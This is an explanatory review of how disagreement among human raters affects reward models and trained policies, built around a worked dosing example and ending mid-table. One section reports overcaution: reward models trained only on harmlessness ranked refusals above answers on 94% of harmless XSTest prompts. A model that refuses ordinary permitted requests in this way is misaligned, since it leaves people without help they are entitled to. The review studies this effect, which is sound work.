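Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model with good properties need not produce a policy that shares them, so it matters whether researchers have seen each effect of disagreement in reward models or in policies. They have found overconfidence about contested answers in trained reward models, and effects of the rating scale and the choice of raters in trained policies. Interference between criteria appears mainly in reward models. The evidence that a learner can mistake someone's description for a value comes from theory, simulations and robots. None of these studies recorded the category each rater had in mind, so they can't show how much of the disagreement came from differences in description.

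### Confidence about contested answers

A reward model trained on every rater's choice should be less confident about answers that divide raters. Majority labels remove this information because they record a 60–40 win and a 100–0 win the same way.

For both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every individual label. They started from Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested each reward model on 500 new pairs from the dataset it was trained on. For Bradley-Terry models, they recorded the predicted probability that a rater would choose the response the model scored higher, which can't fall below 50%. For HelpSteer2, they also trained regression models, which predict a response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and recorded the gap between each model's predictions for the two responses.

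| Reward model | Training labels | Pairs with an agreed winner | Pairs most raters called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, MultiPref | Majority | 79% | 66% |
| Bradley-Terry, MultiPref | All | 67% | 58% |
| Bradley-Terry, HelpSteer2 | Majority | 75% | 67% |
| Bradley-Terry, HelpSteer2 | All | 72% | 63% |
| Regression, HelpSteer2 | Majority | 1.57 points | 0.86 points |
| Regression, HelpSteer2 | All | 0.68 points | 0.34 points |

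Training on all the labels made the models less confident overall, even on pairs where raters agreed. Zhang and colleagues report that contested pairs still received gaps similar to those of agreed pairs, whichever labels the models were trained on. The regression model trained on majority labels gave contested pairs an average gap of 1.22 points, about halfway between its gaps for ties and for agreed winners, so "similar" is a little strong here. But the gap was larger, at 1.34 points, for pairs where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions.

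They also tested whether a small gap predicted that raters would disagree. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair from the rest, so guessing gives 0.5. Their six single-score models got between 0.438 and 0.489, and two larger published reward models got 0.400 and 0.494. Results below 0.5 may partly reflect the comparison group, because any ties in it would also have small gaps. Even so, a developer could not have used the gaps to find contested pairs.

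Keeping every label may not help because each output gets a single score that has to fit several comparisons. This is why the fit in the worked example overstates the preference for Full over Refusal. A real reward model also has to predict from the text of a new pair whether people will disagree about it. The text contains some clues, since reward models that predict a spread of scores do better than chance on the same test.

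AI judges, which developers often use to compare finished systems, can be just as decisive. Zhang and colleagues tested a standard judging prompt on the same datasets. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 73.1% of agreed pairs, 73.8% of contested pairs and 42.6% of ties. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often for contested pairs (57.3%) than for agreed ones (64.6%).

The judge also favoured particular kinds of answer. In contested MultiPref pairs where one response complied and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both responses refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while those that plainly stated an inability to help won 22%. A judge with these tendencies would probably put both Full and Cautious above Refusal. A developer who used such a judge to choose between policies would overrule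 the 40 raters who put Refusal above Full, perhaps without noticing the disagreement.

### Mistaking a description for a value

If a reward model is trained on the assumption that everyone saw Full as health information, the obvious explanation for 40 raters putting it last is that they dislike health information. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model must generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who never rated anything. A mistaken explanation of the ratings can cause errors in all three cases.

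Suppose another user asks which strengths a blood-pressure tablet comes in. All 100 raters would see a specific answer as health information and prefer it to a general reply that refers the user to a doctor. A reward model that carried over the gap between Cautious and Full would predict that only 42% of them prefer the specific answer. If the two replies started out equally likely, a policy trained with β = 5 would give the general reply 82% of the time. A real reward model might do better by learning to distinguish this question from a request to change a dose, but the comparison records don't show that the 40 raters cared about this distinction.

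*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a related mistake, in which a robot is wrong about the options a person had. For example, a robot that watches someone buy peanuts will misjudge their tastes if it is wrong about what else was on the shelf. In the most extreme case, the robot interprets the person's feedback as the worst possible for their true reward, and shifts its estimate strongly towards the opposite reward. Some mistakes about the options are far less harmful than others, so the paper suggests that designers could deliberately err towards those.

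The 40 raters come close to that extreme. Their ranking reverses two of the three comparisons they would have made if they had seen Full as health information, so a learner that assumes they saw it that way gets feedback only one reversal short of the worst they could have given.

Rane and colleagues, whose maze experiments involved walkers unaware of shortcuts, give a formula for how much harm such a mistake can do in tasks with many steps. It limits the difference in performance between a policy based on the person's own understanding of the task and one that assumes the person understood it perfectly:

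performance gap ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

Here γ sets how much future rewards count, and R_max is the largest reward for a single step. D measures how wrong the person's expectations about the effects of actions are, on a scale from 0 to 2. Suppose D = 0.02 and R_max = 1. With γ = 0.9, the gap is at most 1.8 points, while the largest possible difference between any two policies is 20. With γ = 0.99, the limit rises to 198 out of a possible 200, so a slight misunderstanding could in principle be disastrous in a long task.

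The formula gives a worst case rather than a prediction. It also covers mistakes about the consequences of actions, but a rater who judges one finished response isn't planning any actions. With no later steps to consider, γ and the limit are both zero, even though the rater may have described the response in a way the learner doesn't expect.

Robots that learn from physical corrections can make a similar error. For example, someone might push a robot arm away from a laptop and happen to lower it a little. If the robot tracks only the arm's height above the table and learns from every push, it will infer that the person wants the arm lower. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reports significant unintended learning when a robot learned indiscriminately from corrections it could not explain.

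The same paper estimates how well the features in the robot's model explain each correction. The estimate was close to zero for corrections that concerned a feature missing from the model, and higher for those the model could explain. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a robot that learned less from poorly explained corrections showed significantly less unintended learning and still learned well from relevant ones. However, the method doesn't identify the missing feature.

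This kind of check probably wouldn't catch the problem in the worked example. It flags only choices that the learner can't explain, and the false explanation fits the 40 rankings very well.

### Interference between helpfulness and harmlessness

Reward models also have to combine judgements that people made under different criteria. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, which keeps helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separate. They trained reward models on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons or both, starting from six small language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They did three training runs for each combination of language model and data, producing 54 reward models.

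The two parts roughly stand in for two groups of raters who describe answers differently. One of Tanwar and Atanasova's examples is a request for an email, which can look like an ordinary question or a breach of privacy. The harmlessness-only model scored a refusal higher, while the other two scored the informative answer higher.

The table shows how often each kind of reward model gave the better response the higher score, averaged over all base models. XSTest is a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution. Some prompts are unsafe, and others are harmless but contain alarming words.

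| Test | Better response | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refusal | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, safe prompts | Answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

The reward models trained only on harmlessness preferred the wrong response for 94% of the safe prompts. This is the clearest measurement of a reward model extending caution to harmless requests. However, the cause was training on one criterion, and the study didn't test whether differences in how raters describe outputs have the same effect.

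Tanwar and Atanasova argue that the two criteria interfere with each other when developers combine them. Of the items that at least one specialist model judged correctly, the combined model also judged an average of 57% correctly on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. This retention score was high for simple behaviour, such as refusing offensive requests, and much lower for tests that penalise answers which look helpful but ignore the instructions.

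This standard is demanding because whenever the two specialists disagree about a pair, one of them must be right, even if it always prefers refusals. The XSTest results are more favorable to combined training. Averaged over the two XSTest rows, the harmlessness specialists score 52% and the helpfulness specialists 51%, both close to chance, while the combined models score 75%. Only the combined models had learned to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar.

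Combining criteria may also reduce accuracy less in larger models. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, the combined version of the smallest SmolLM2 model was about 6 points less accurate than its specialists. The difference was 4 points for the middle-sized model and 1 point for the largest. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend, so it is unclear whether it would hold in the far larger models that companies use.

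To look for the source of the interference, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation in each reward model. The helpfulness and harmlessness specialists shared about half of these neurons, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the combined models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons in only one specialist's top 10% lowered accuracy by about one point at most.

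They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the combined model to see whether the two specialists pushed its accuracy in the same direction. Scores range from −1 (always in opposite directions) to +1 (always in the same direction). The shared neurons averaged −0.5 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, which is little sign of conflict. The evidence that the two criteria compete for the same neurons therefore comes mainly from eight harmlessness tests.

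### From score gaps to behaviour

Tanwar and Atanasova did not train policies, and errors in the scores can grow during that training. Suppose Full, Cautious and Refusal start out equally likely and training weights each one by e^(β × score), as in the ideal case. The first two rows below use the fitted rewards from the worked example. The last two show the result if 15 of the 40 raters saw Full as health information, which would change the fitted rewards to 2.17 for Full, 1.75 for Cautious and 0 for Refusal.

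| Raters who see Full as information | β | Cautious | Full | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 60 | 5 | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 75 | 1 | 37% | 56% | 6% |
| 75 | 5 | 11% | 89% | under 0.1% |

With light training (β = 1), the policy still gives all three answers fairly often. At β = 5 it mostly gives one, and those 15 raters determine which one. The share of Full answers rises from 18% to 89%, although nobody's values have changed. A developer who looked only at the policy might conclude that the second group of raters cared much less about safety.

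These figures are calculations that assume training reaches the ideal optimum. They also depend on the starting model. If it gave Full ten times as often as Cautious, Full would still be about twice as likely as Cautious after training at β = 5 with the original 60–40 split.

### Evidence from trained policies

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how choices about raters and ratings affect fine-tuned language models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. About three people scored each response from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The researchers used the toxicity and emotional awareness ratings to fine-tune seven language models, mostly with Direct Preference Optimization.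 GPT-4o mini then scored the models' outputs.

Raters gave differing scores in 85.3% of cases, even though they had all read the same definitions. This figure counts any difference, including a 4 against a 5, so it can be high even when disagreements are small. For example, if three raters each independently chose a 4 half the time, a 3 a quarter of the time and a 5 a quarter of the time, they would differ on 84% of responses, but never by more than two points.

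Participants also described some responses in ways that might seem incompatible. Of the responses they rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic. A training label that records only one of these qualities would leave out the other.

To compare rating scales, Ali and colleagues converted the five-point toxicity ratings into three-point and two-point versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, training lowered average toxicity by 0.242 with the five-point ratings, 0.225 with the three-point version and 0.198 with the two-point version. Participants had used the five-point scale throughout, so this comparison shows the effect of discarding detail afterwards. They might have judged the responses differently if given only two choices. The two-point version also left out every neutral rating.

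The handling of disagreement made a bigger difference:

| Toxicity labels used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest score | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's score | 0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous scores | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But their results don't separate the effect of keeping disagreement from the effect of having more training data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 responses, so using one label per response discards about two thirds of the ratings, and requiring unanimity leaves even fewer examples.

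Averaging also merges the raters' scores into one, yet it worked almost as well as keeping them all. Majority voting may have done worse because three people using a five-point scale often choose three different scores. The researchers broke such ties at random, which would explain why majority voting was barely better than using one rater's score. A less toxic policy also doesn't necessarily represent the people who disagreed.

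The study offers some evidence that criteria also interfere with each other in policies. Training on toxicity alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, but training on toxicity and emotional awareness together lowered it by only 0.159. Emotional awareness improved by about the same amount whether the researchers trained on it alone or on both criteria. The choice of algorithm mattered more. With the same combined data, Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method, lowered toxicity by 0.020.

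The choice of raters had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups.

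GPT-4o mini's scores don't establish that some groups give better feedback. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a response a higher emotional awareness rating, so the groups may have understood the term differently. GPT-4o mini also had to apply its own interpretation when scoring the results. A policy could therefore learn exactly what Black participants meant by emotional awareness and still score lower if that interpretation differed from theirs. The researchers checked GPT-4o mini against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but this can't show whether its scores matched each group's understanding equally well.

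## How to tell a difference of description from a difference of values

In the blood-pressure example, 40 raters put Full last. The developers can't find out why from the comparison records, however many they collect. They can rule out some explanations by asking the same raters again or by letting them abstain. To tell a difference of description from a difference of values, they have to ask raters how they classify Full, or change the classification and see whether the ranking changes too.

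### What repeats and abstentions reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a limit on what forced choices can reveal when nobody records which rater gave which answer. Score a choice of Full over Cautious as +1, the opposite choice as −1 and no preference as 0. Three quantities then describe the raters' views on this pair:

- μ is the average score, which gives the overall direction of preference.
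- τ is *persistent disagreement*. Each rater has an average score over many repetitions of the question, and τ is the variance of these averages across raters.
- α is the share of answers in which the rater has no preference.

If a rater with no preference picks at random when forced to choose, anonymous choices determine μ and nothing else. Any α up to 1 − |μ| fits the data, along with any τ up to 1 − α − μ². In the worked example, 60% of raters prefer Full to Cautious, so μ is 0.2. Three very different populations would produce this result:

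| Population | Same rater asked twice disagrees | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 choose Full 60% of the time | 48% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 always choose Full, 80 have no preference | 40% | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 60 always choose Full, 40 always choose Cautious | 0% | 0.96 | 0 |

In all three populations, two different raters disagree 48% of the time. Better statistics can't tell the populations apart, because their anonymous data are the same. Any test for distinguishing two of them will be wrong at least 50% of the time in one of them.

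Asking each rater twice reveals τ. If the two answers are independent apart from the rater's own tendency, their product averages μ² + τ, while the product of two different raters' answers averages μ². It follows that

disagreement between different raters − disagreement within the same rater = τ / 2

The raters in the worked example never contradict themselves, so the difference is 0.48 and τ is 0.96. An abstain option measures α directly. In general, a developer needs both repeats and an abstain option, because repeats alone can't distinguish a weak preference from frequent indifference. Repeats are enough here because 0.96 is the highest τ possible when μ = 0.2, which rules out hidden abstentions.

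Repeats can mislead if raters remember their first answer. In the second population, 80 people who picked at random and then repeated their pick from memory would look like people with firm views, and τ would be 0.96 instead of 0.16.

A precise estimate for a single pair also requires many answers. The bound that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires about 880 repeated pairs of answers and 3,500 single answers to guarantee an error below 0.2 with 95% probability. A developer who only wants the average τ of a dataset needs far fewer answers per pair, because they can average the two disagreement rates over many pairs. The researchers tested their results only on synthetic data built to match the theory.

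### Persistent disagreement can have either cause

A high τ rules out indifference and random error as the main explanation, but it can't distinguish a difference of description from a difference of values, because both persist. The 40 raters would put Full last every time whether they described it differently or had different values. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ may reflect lasting values, different rubrics or hidden interpretations of the task.

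Raters who consistently read "helpful" in different ways can also produce a high τ. Psychologists call this a failure of *measurement invariance*, the property that a question measures the same thing in every group of people. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest improving the question if raters understand it differently. They consider personalised models only if the raters' values differ.

### Choices among three or more answers

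Researchers have also asked whether richer comparisons could reveal hidden groups without repeated questions. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, with different weights for different raters. If half the raters have one set of weights and half have the opposite weights, the raters will split 50–50 on every pair of answers. A population with no preferences would produce the same split, so one binary choice per rater can't identify the distribution of weights, even with infinitely many raters.

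A choice among three answers can distinguish raters with opposed preferences from indifferent ones. Suppose the answers have specificity scores of 0, 1 and 2, and half the raters give specificity a weight of 2 and half give it −2. Under the usual logistic formula, about 44% choose the least specific answer, 44% the most specific and 12% the one in the middle. Indifferent raters would choose each answer a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier result from econometrics to show that, with enough variety in the answers' features, one such choice per rater identifies the whole distribution of weights.

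Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion without using features. They assume that raters' utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution and try to learn how they correlate, such as whether people who like one dosing answer also like another. Infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of shares of raters preferring each answer in a pair, but raters' choices of the best of three answers identify a single pattern.

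Both results depend on the assumed model. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues drop the features, work directly with the distribution of preference orderings, and find that choices from varying sets of options only narrow down that distribution. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' estimator also requires every ranking of any three answers to occur with some minimum probability. The worked example violates this requirement because nobody ranks Refusal above Cautious.

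If each rater has a fixed ranking, the pairwise shares in the worked example are enough to identify the two groups. Everyone prefers Cautious to Refusal, so the 60% who prefer Full to Cautious must also prefer Full to Refusal. Full's total support against Refusal is also 60%, so the other 40% must rank Full last.

But finding the groups doesn't explain why they differ. The model Chidambaram and colleagues use, like Dai and Fleisig's, gives each answer the same features for every rater, so it would treat a difference in how raters describe an answer as a difference in how they weight its features.

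Kops and Pasichnichenko (2026) study a more general version of this problem in *Identifying Behavioral Types*. They show that an analyst with some qualitative knowledge of how types choose can recover hidden types from aggregate choices if and only if the types behave differently enough. Raters who reject Full because of how they describe it and raters who reject it because of their values behave identically when they rank these three answers, so a useful test needs a question that the two groups would answer differently.

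### Recording each rater's category

The most direct approach is to ask raters how they classify Full and check whether those who chose the same category also rank it the same way. In the worked example, they do. If all 100 had chosen "health information" and still split 60–40 over its ranking, the disagreement would point to a difference of values.

Real results would probably fall in between. Suppose 60 raters choose "health information" and 54 of them prefer Full to Cautious, while 40 choose "unlicensed medical advice" and 6 of them prefer Full. Full still wins 60% overall. On the scale from −1 to +1, the average preference is 0.8 in the first category and −0.7 in the second. If raters answer consistently, the persistent disagreement of 0.96 then splits into two parts:

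- Differences between the categories contribute 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2)² + 0.4 × (−0.7 − 0.2)² = 0.54.
- Differences within the categories contribute the remaining 0.42.

The category therefore accounts for about 56% of the disagreement. This is a statistical association, and it depends heavily on the list of categories. If the list is too coarse, two raters may both choose "health information" while imagining users with different purposes, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. If raters write their own labels, nearly everyone may end up in a separate category, leaving no disagreement within any of them.

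Labels that contain a judgement are another problem. Few people would choose "unlicensed medical advice" and then rank the answer first, so raters who choose that label are almost certain to agree. Developers could ask plainer questions, such as whether Full names a dose and whether it tells this user to take it. Raters could then more easily agree on what the answer does while disagreeing about how good it is.

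### Fixing the description and asking again

Developers can also stipulate a description. They could tell raters to treat Full as general health information that the assistant may give, and ask for the ranking again. The two explanations then predict different answers from the 40:

| Instruction | If the cause is description | If the cause is values |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full last | Full last |
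| Treat Full as general health information | Full first | Full last |
| Treat Full as unlicensed medical advice | Full last | Full last |

Only the second instruction distinguishes between the explanations. The third is still useful for the other 60 raters. If they share the 40 raters' view of unlicensed advice, they should now also rank Full last.

The test assumes that raters can accept a description they wouldn't have chosen. Someone who thinks Full plainly tells a patient what to take may ignore the instruction, and the developers would then mistake a disagreement about description for a difference in values. A rater may also comply because the instruction seems to reveal the answer the developers want.

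The wording can also change more than the description. "The assistant may give this information" implies that someone has approved it, which could reassure a rater who had classified Full correctly but worried about the risk. Adding facts instead, for example that the dose comes from the leaflet and the user already has a prescription, makes the description easier to accept. But raters would then be judging a different situation, in which Full may actually be safer.

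### Anchoring vignettes

Some of the disagreement between raters' scores may come from how they use the scale. *Anchoring vignettes* are short, fixed cases that everyone rates along with the real one. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) describes their use in happiness research, where people also rate the well-being of hypothetical others so that researchers can adjust for differences in how they answer.

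Suppose one rater scores Full's risk as 3 out of 10 and another scores it as 7. Both also score two other replies, one that only names the medicine and one that tells a stranger to double the dose. The first rater gives these 1 and 5, and the second gives them 5 and 9. Each has put Full halfway between the other two replies, so they may see the same risk but use different parts of the scale. If the second rater had instead given those two replies 1 and 5, the raters would still disagree about Full's risk.

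Vignettes can also show where raters draw category boundaries. Raters could classify a series of replies that moves gradually from "adults usually take this range" to "take this amount tomorrow". If the 40 start applying the label "medical advice" earlier in the series than the 60 do, and Full falls between the two boundaries, this would support the view that the groups differ in how they describe Full.

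The method assumes that raters apply the same standards to the vignettes as to the real answer, and that they all understand the vignettes the same way. The second assumption is harder to rely on here because the vignettes are also replies that raters might describe differently. They work best if raters agree on what varies between the replies, such as how directly each one addresses the user, and disagree only about where a category begins. They help less if one rater sorts the replies by specificity and another by whether they mention a doctor.

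Inconsistent answers to vignettes can at least show which answers to examine. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), participants who rated a clearly better life below a worse one could revise the rating or explain it. An explanation might show that the rater understood the case in an unexpected way.

### Differential item functioning

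Test designers face a similar problem when one group does worse on an exam question. The group may know less, or the question may mean something different to them. *Differential item functioning* occurs when people with the same level of an underlying trait have different chances of giving a particular answer depending on their group. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews the methods for detecting it.

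To use these methods, the developers would show each rater several answers and ask whether each is safe to give. Let θ be a rater's tolerance of medical risk, and let p be the probability of a yes for answer j from someone in group g. The model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = (a_j + γ_jg) × θ + d_j + δ_jg

Here a_j measures how strongly the response depends on θ, and d_j sets how readily people in a reference group say yes. Both δ_jg and γ_jg are zero for the reference group. For another group, δ_jg shifts the response by the same amount at every level of tolerance θ, while γ_jg makes the shift depend on θ.

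Suppose Full has a = 1 and d = 0, and pharmacists have δ = 1.5 and γ = 0. Among people with risk tolerance θ = 0, 50% of the reference group and 82% of pharmacists call Full safe. Among those with θ = 1, 73% and 92% do. The groups differ even at the same risk tolerance, perhaps because pharmacists recognise standard leaflet text.

The difficulty is that nobody observes θ directly. Researchers estimate it from the responses, so they need some items, called *anchors*, that work the same way in both groups. Wallin and Huang illustrate what happens with a bad anchor. Imagine their five items as five answers to medical questions, with a = 1 for each, and suppose both groups have the same average tolerance:

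| | Shifts (δ) for the five answers | Second group's extra tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0 |
| Fifth answer used as the anchor | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0 | 0.8 |

Both rows predict exactly the same responses. In the first, the groups have the same values but respond differently to two answers. In the second, one group tolerates more risk and four answers look unusual. The responses alone therefore can't distinguish a difference of description from a difference of values, and the conclusion depends on the choice of anchor.

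If nobody knows which answers are safe anchors, one solution is to choose the version with the smallest total of absolute shifts, which sets the median shift to zero. This recovers the true values here, but it works only if most answers mean the same thing to both groups. If the true shifts were 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the median would be 0.8, so setting it to zero would make the three shifted answers look unshifted and the groups appear to differ in tolerance when they don't. Raters who describe every dosing answer differently could easily produce this pattern.

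A rater's answer to a single question isn't enough to tell a difference of description from a difference of values. Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, proposes a method for surveys with only one question, but advises against using it in place of several questions. In his analysis of a question about happiness, people in Indonesia gave higher scores than his model's baseline. He notes that they may be happier or may just tend to choose higher numbers, and that one question can't show which. Likewise, the developers can't tell which kind of difference they have by asking about Full alone.

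The method also requires dividing the raters into groups. The developers could use profession or language, but they don't know in advance what the 40 raters have in common. Splitting raters by their answer to Full would be circular. Some methods estimate hidden groups and shifted items together, but Wallin and Huang list doing so as an open problem when researchers must also select the anchors from the data.

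Even when a result is sound, a difference in values could look like a difference in description if the model omits a relevant value. The model above has only one value dimension, tolerance of risk. If raters also differ in how much they care about patients' freedom to decide, people with the same θ may still disagree about Full. Wallin and Huang warn that leaving out a relevant dimension can produce apparent differences in how an item works.

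Research has found that groups of annotators can fail tests of invariance, but hasn't traced those failures to differences in how annotators describe what they rate. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) compared hate speech annotators by age and by personality. The groups failed a test of strict invariance, which normally requires even the random variation in their answers to match. One group may therefore have understood the questions differently, or may only have answered less consistently. The researchers say the patterns don't directly show how annotators' beliefs about hate speech differ.

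### How ToxiREX sorted its disagreements

Another approach is to have annotators describe an item in detail and then work out together why they disagreed. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this with potentially toxic Reddit comments. For each comment, three annotators first judged whether it could be toxic, then wrote down what it implied, and then identified whom the implication was about and what it attributed to them, such as bad behaviour or future harm.

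The analysis covered 47 English comments on which all three had agreed at the early steps, including that a toxic implication was present. The annotators reviewed one another's answers and put each remaining disagreement into one of five classes:

- **Error:** someone had made a mistake.
- **Orthogonal:** they disagreed "in name only", because the different answers were all correct.
- **Conditional:** the disagreement followed from one at an earlier step.
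- **Subjective:** they had different perspectives, usually because they interpreted the comment differently.
- **Disjunct:** none of the other classes fitted, usually because an annotator fundamentally rejected another's interpretation.

In one orthogonal case, the comment was about police violence at a Belgian protest. One annotator wrote that the police had behaved badly compared with the protesters, while the others wrote only that the police had behaved badly. In a disjunct case, the comment equated Antifa with the Proud Boys and proposed putting both in one cell to fight. One annotator took this to mean harm to Antifa in particular, and another to both groups.

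The conditional class matters most for rankings. Annotators could name a comparison group only if they thought the comment made a comparison, so disagreement about the first question carried over to the second. Schouten and colleagues classed 25 of the 47 comments as conditional on the question of who was being compared. Likewise, the raters in the worked example disagree once, about what Full is, and this leads them to disagree on two of their three comparisons. Counting those two disagreements separately would overstate how far apart the raters are.

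Schouten and colleagues conclude that many apparent disagreements were not real. On each question, annotators gave the same answer, made an error or disagreed in name only for at least 72% of the comments not classed as conditional. For the description as a whole, the figure was 43%, so more than half the comments still involved a subjective or disjunct disagreement.

These classes also rely on the annotators' explanations of their own disagreements. The annotators had seen their colleagues' answers and settled some cases by discussion, which may have made them more willing to accept that several answers were right. The sample was small, and the English annotators were experts. The study didn't measure the annotators' values, so its "subjective" class can't be divided neatly into differences of description and differences of values.

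### When the verdict comes first

Most of these tests assume that raters classify an answer before judging it. But a rater may dislike Full at once and then call it "unlicensed medical advice" to justify the reaction. If raters did this, everyone who chose that label would still rank Full last, so perfect agreement within each category would not show that raters classified the answer first.

Having to give a verdict can affect how people describe an item. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments on rule violations, people reported fewer incriminating features when they were also judging whether an item broke a rule. ToxiREX is vulnerable to this effect because its annotators decided whether a comment might be toxic before they described what it implied, so those who said yes had a reason to find a toxic implication.

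Asking raters for the category before the ranking only partly solves the problem. In the study of life satisfaction, researchers randomly assigned participants either to rate several lives first or to choose between gambles on them first, then tested whether the order mattered. Developers could likewise randomize whether raters categorize or rank outputs first. If more raters call Full "unlicensed medical advice" when they rank first, the ranking is influencing the category.

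Even if the order of the questions makes no difference, raters' verdicts may still affect their descriptions, since raters can form a verdict while reading, before anyone asks for it. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments, the order made no significant difference, yet the rule still affected the descriptions. Collecting the categories in an earlier session, with no mention of ranking, would be safer, but a rater could still dislike the output on first reading.

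Assigning the description at random answers the objection. One group ranks the three answers with no instruction, and another is told to treat Full as general health information before ranking them. Because chance decides which raters get the description, their verdicts can't have determined it. The groups should contain different people, because someone who has already ranked Full last may want to stay consistent.

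Suppose 60% of the first group prefer Full to Cautious. If the other 40% reject Full only because of how they describe it, support should rise to 100% in the second group. If they reject it because of their values, or chose their description to fit a verdict they had already reached, support should stay near 60%. A rise to 84% would mean that about 24 of every 40 objectors switch to Full when the description changes, provided the instruction doesn't turn anyone against Full.

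A third group can help rule out mere obedience. Its instruction would praise Full without describing it, for example by calling it well written. If support rises just as much in this group, raters are probably responding to the developers' approval.

The developers can ask at the end whether raters accepted the stipulated description, but they should keep everyone in the main comparison. Raters who rejected the description may have the firmest verdicts, and excluding them would make description seem more important than it is.

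The experiment also needs more raters than the worked example has. With 100 people in each group, a rise from 60% to 84% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the share of objectors won over could be from about 30% to 90%. With 1,000 in each group, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%.

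## Getting raters to agree on the description before they rank

If the developers' tests show that the 40 raters put Full last because they classify it as unlicensed medical advice, the developers can try to settle the classification before anyone ranks. They can write a definition, tell raters more about the case, or have them discuss it. They can also replace the overall ranking with narrow factual questions and score the outputs themselves from the answers.

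### Guidelines that set one view and guidelines that ask for the rater's own

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing raters. With *descriptive* guidelines, developers ask raters for their own views and treat the labels like survey responses. With *prescriptive* guidelines, developers write down one view and ask every rater to apply it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive guidelines, while a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Many projects choose neither, so their labels don't consistently reflect one view or clearly show several.

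To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. All of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but each group had different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
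| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. It is low for the first group because one label was much more common than the other, so raters would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but the short definition didn't help. Raters given the short definition disagreed about much the same posts as those giving personal opinions, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. Telling the raters in the worked example to "penalise unlicensed medical advice" would therefore probably leave them split. They would need a definition that covers answers like Full, ideally with examples.

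If developers want raters to apply one view, a split between raters shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the developers can correct either problem. If they want raters' own views, a split may be what they hoped to record. Even detailed guidelines leave gaps that raters have to fill with their own judgement, and Röttger and colleagues note that this is also true of legal definitions of hate speech.

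### Defining "unlicensed medical advice"

Suppose Full states the usual dose range for the medicine but doesn't tell the user which dose to take. The developers could reasonably define unlicensed medical advice in either of two ways:

| An answer is unlicensed advice if it... | Description of Full | Ranking by all 100 raters |
|---|---|---|
| tells the user which dose to take | Health information | Full, Cautious, Refusal |
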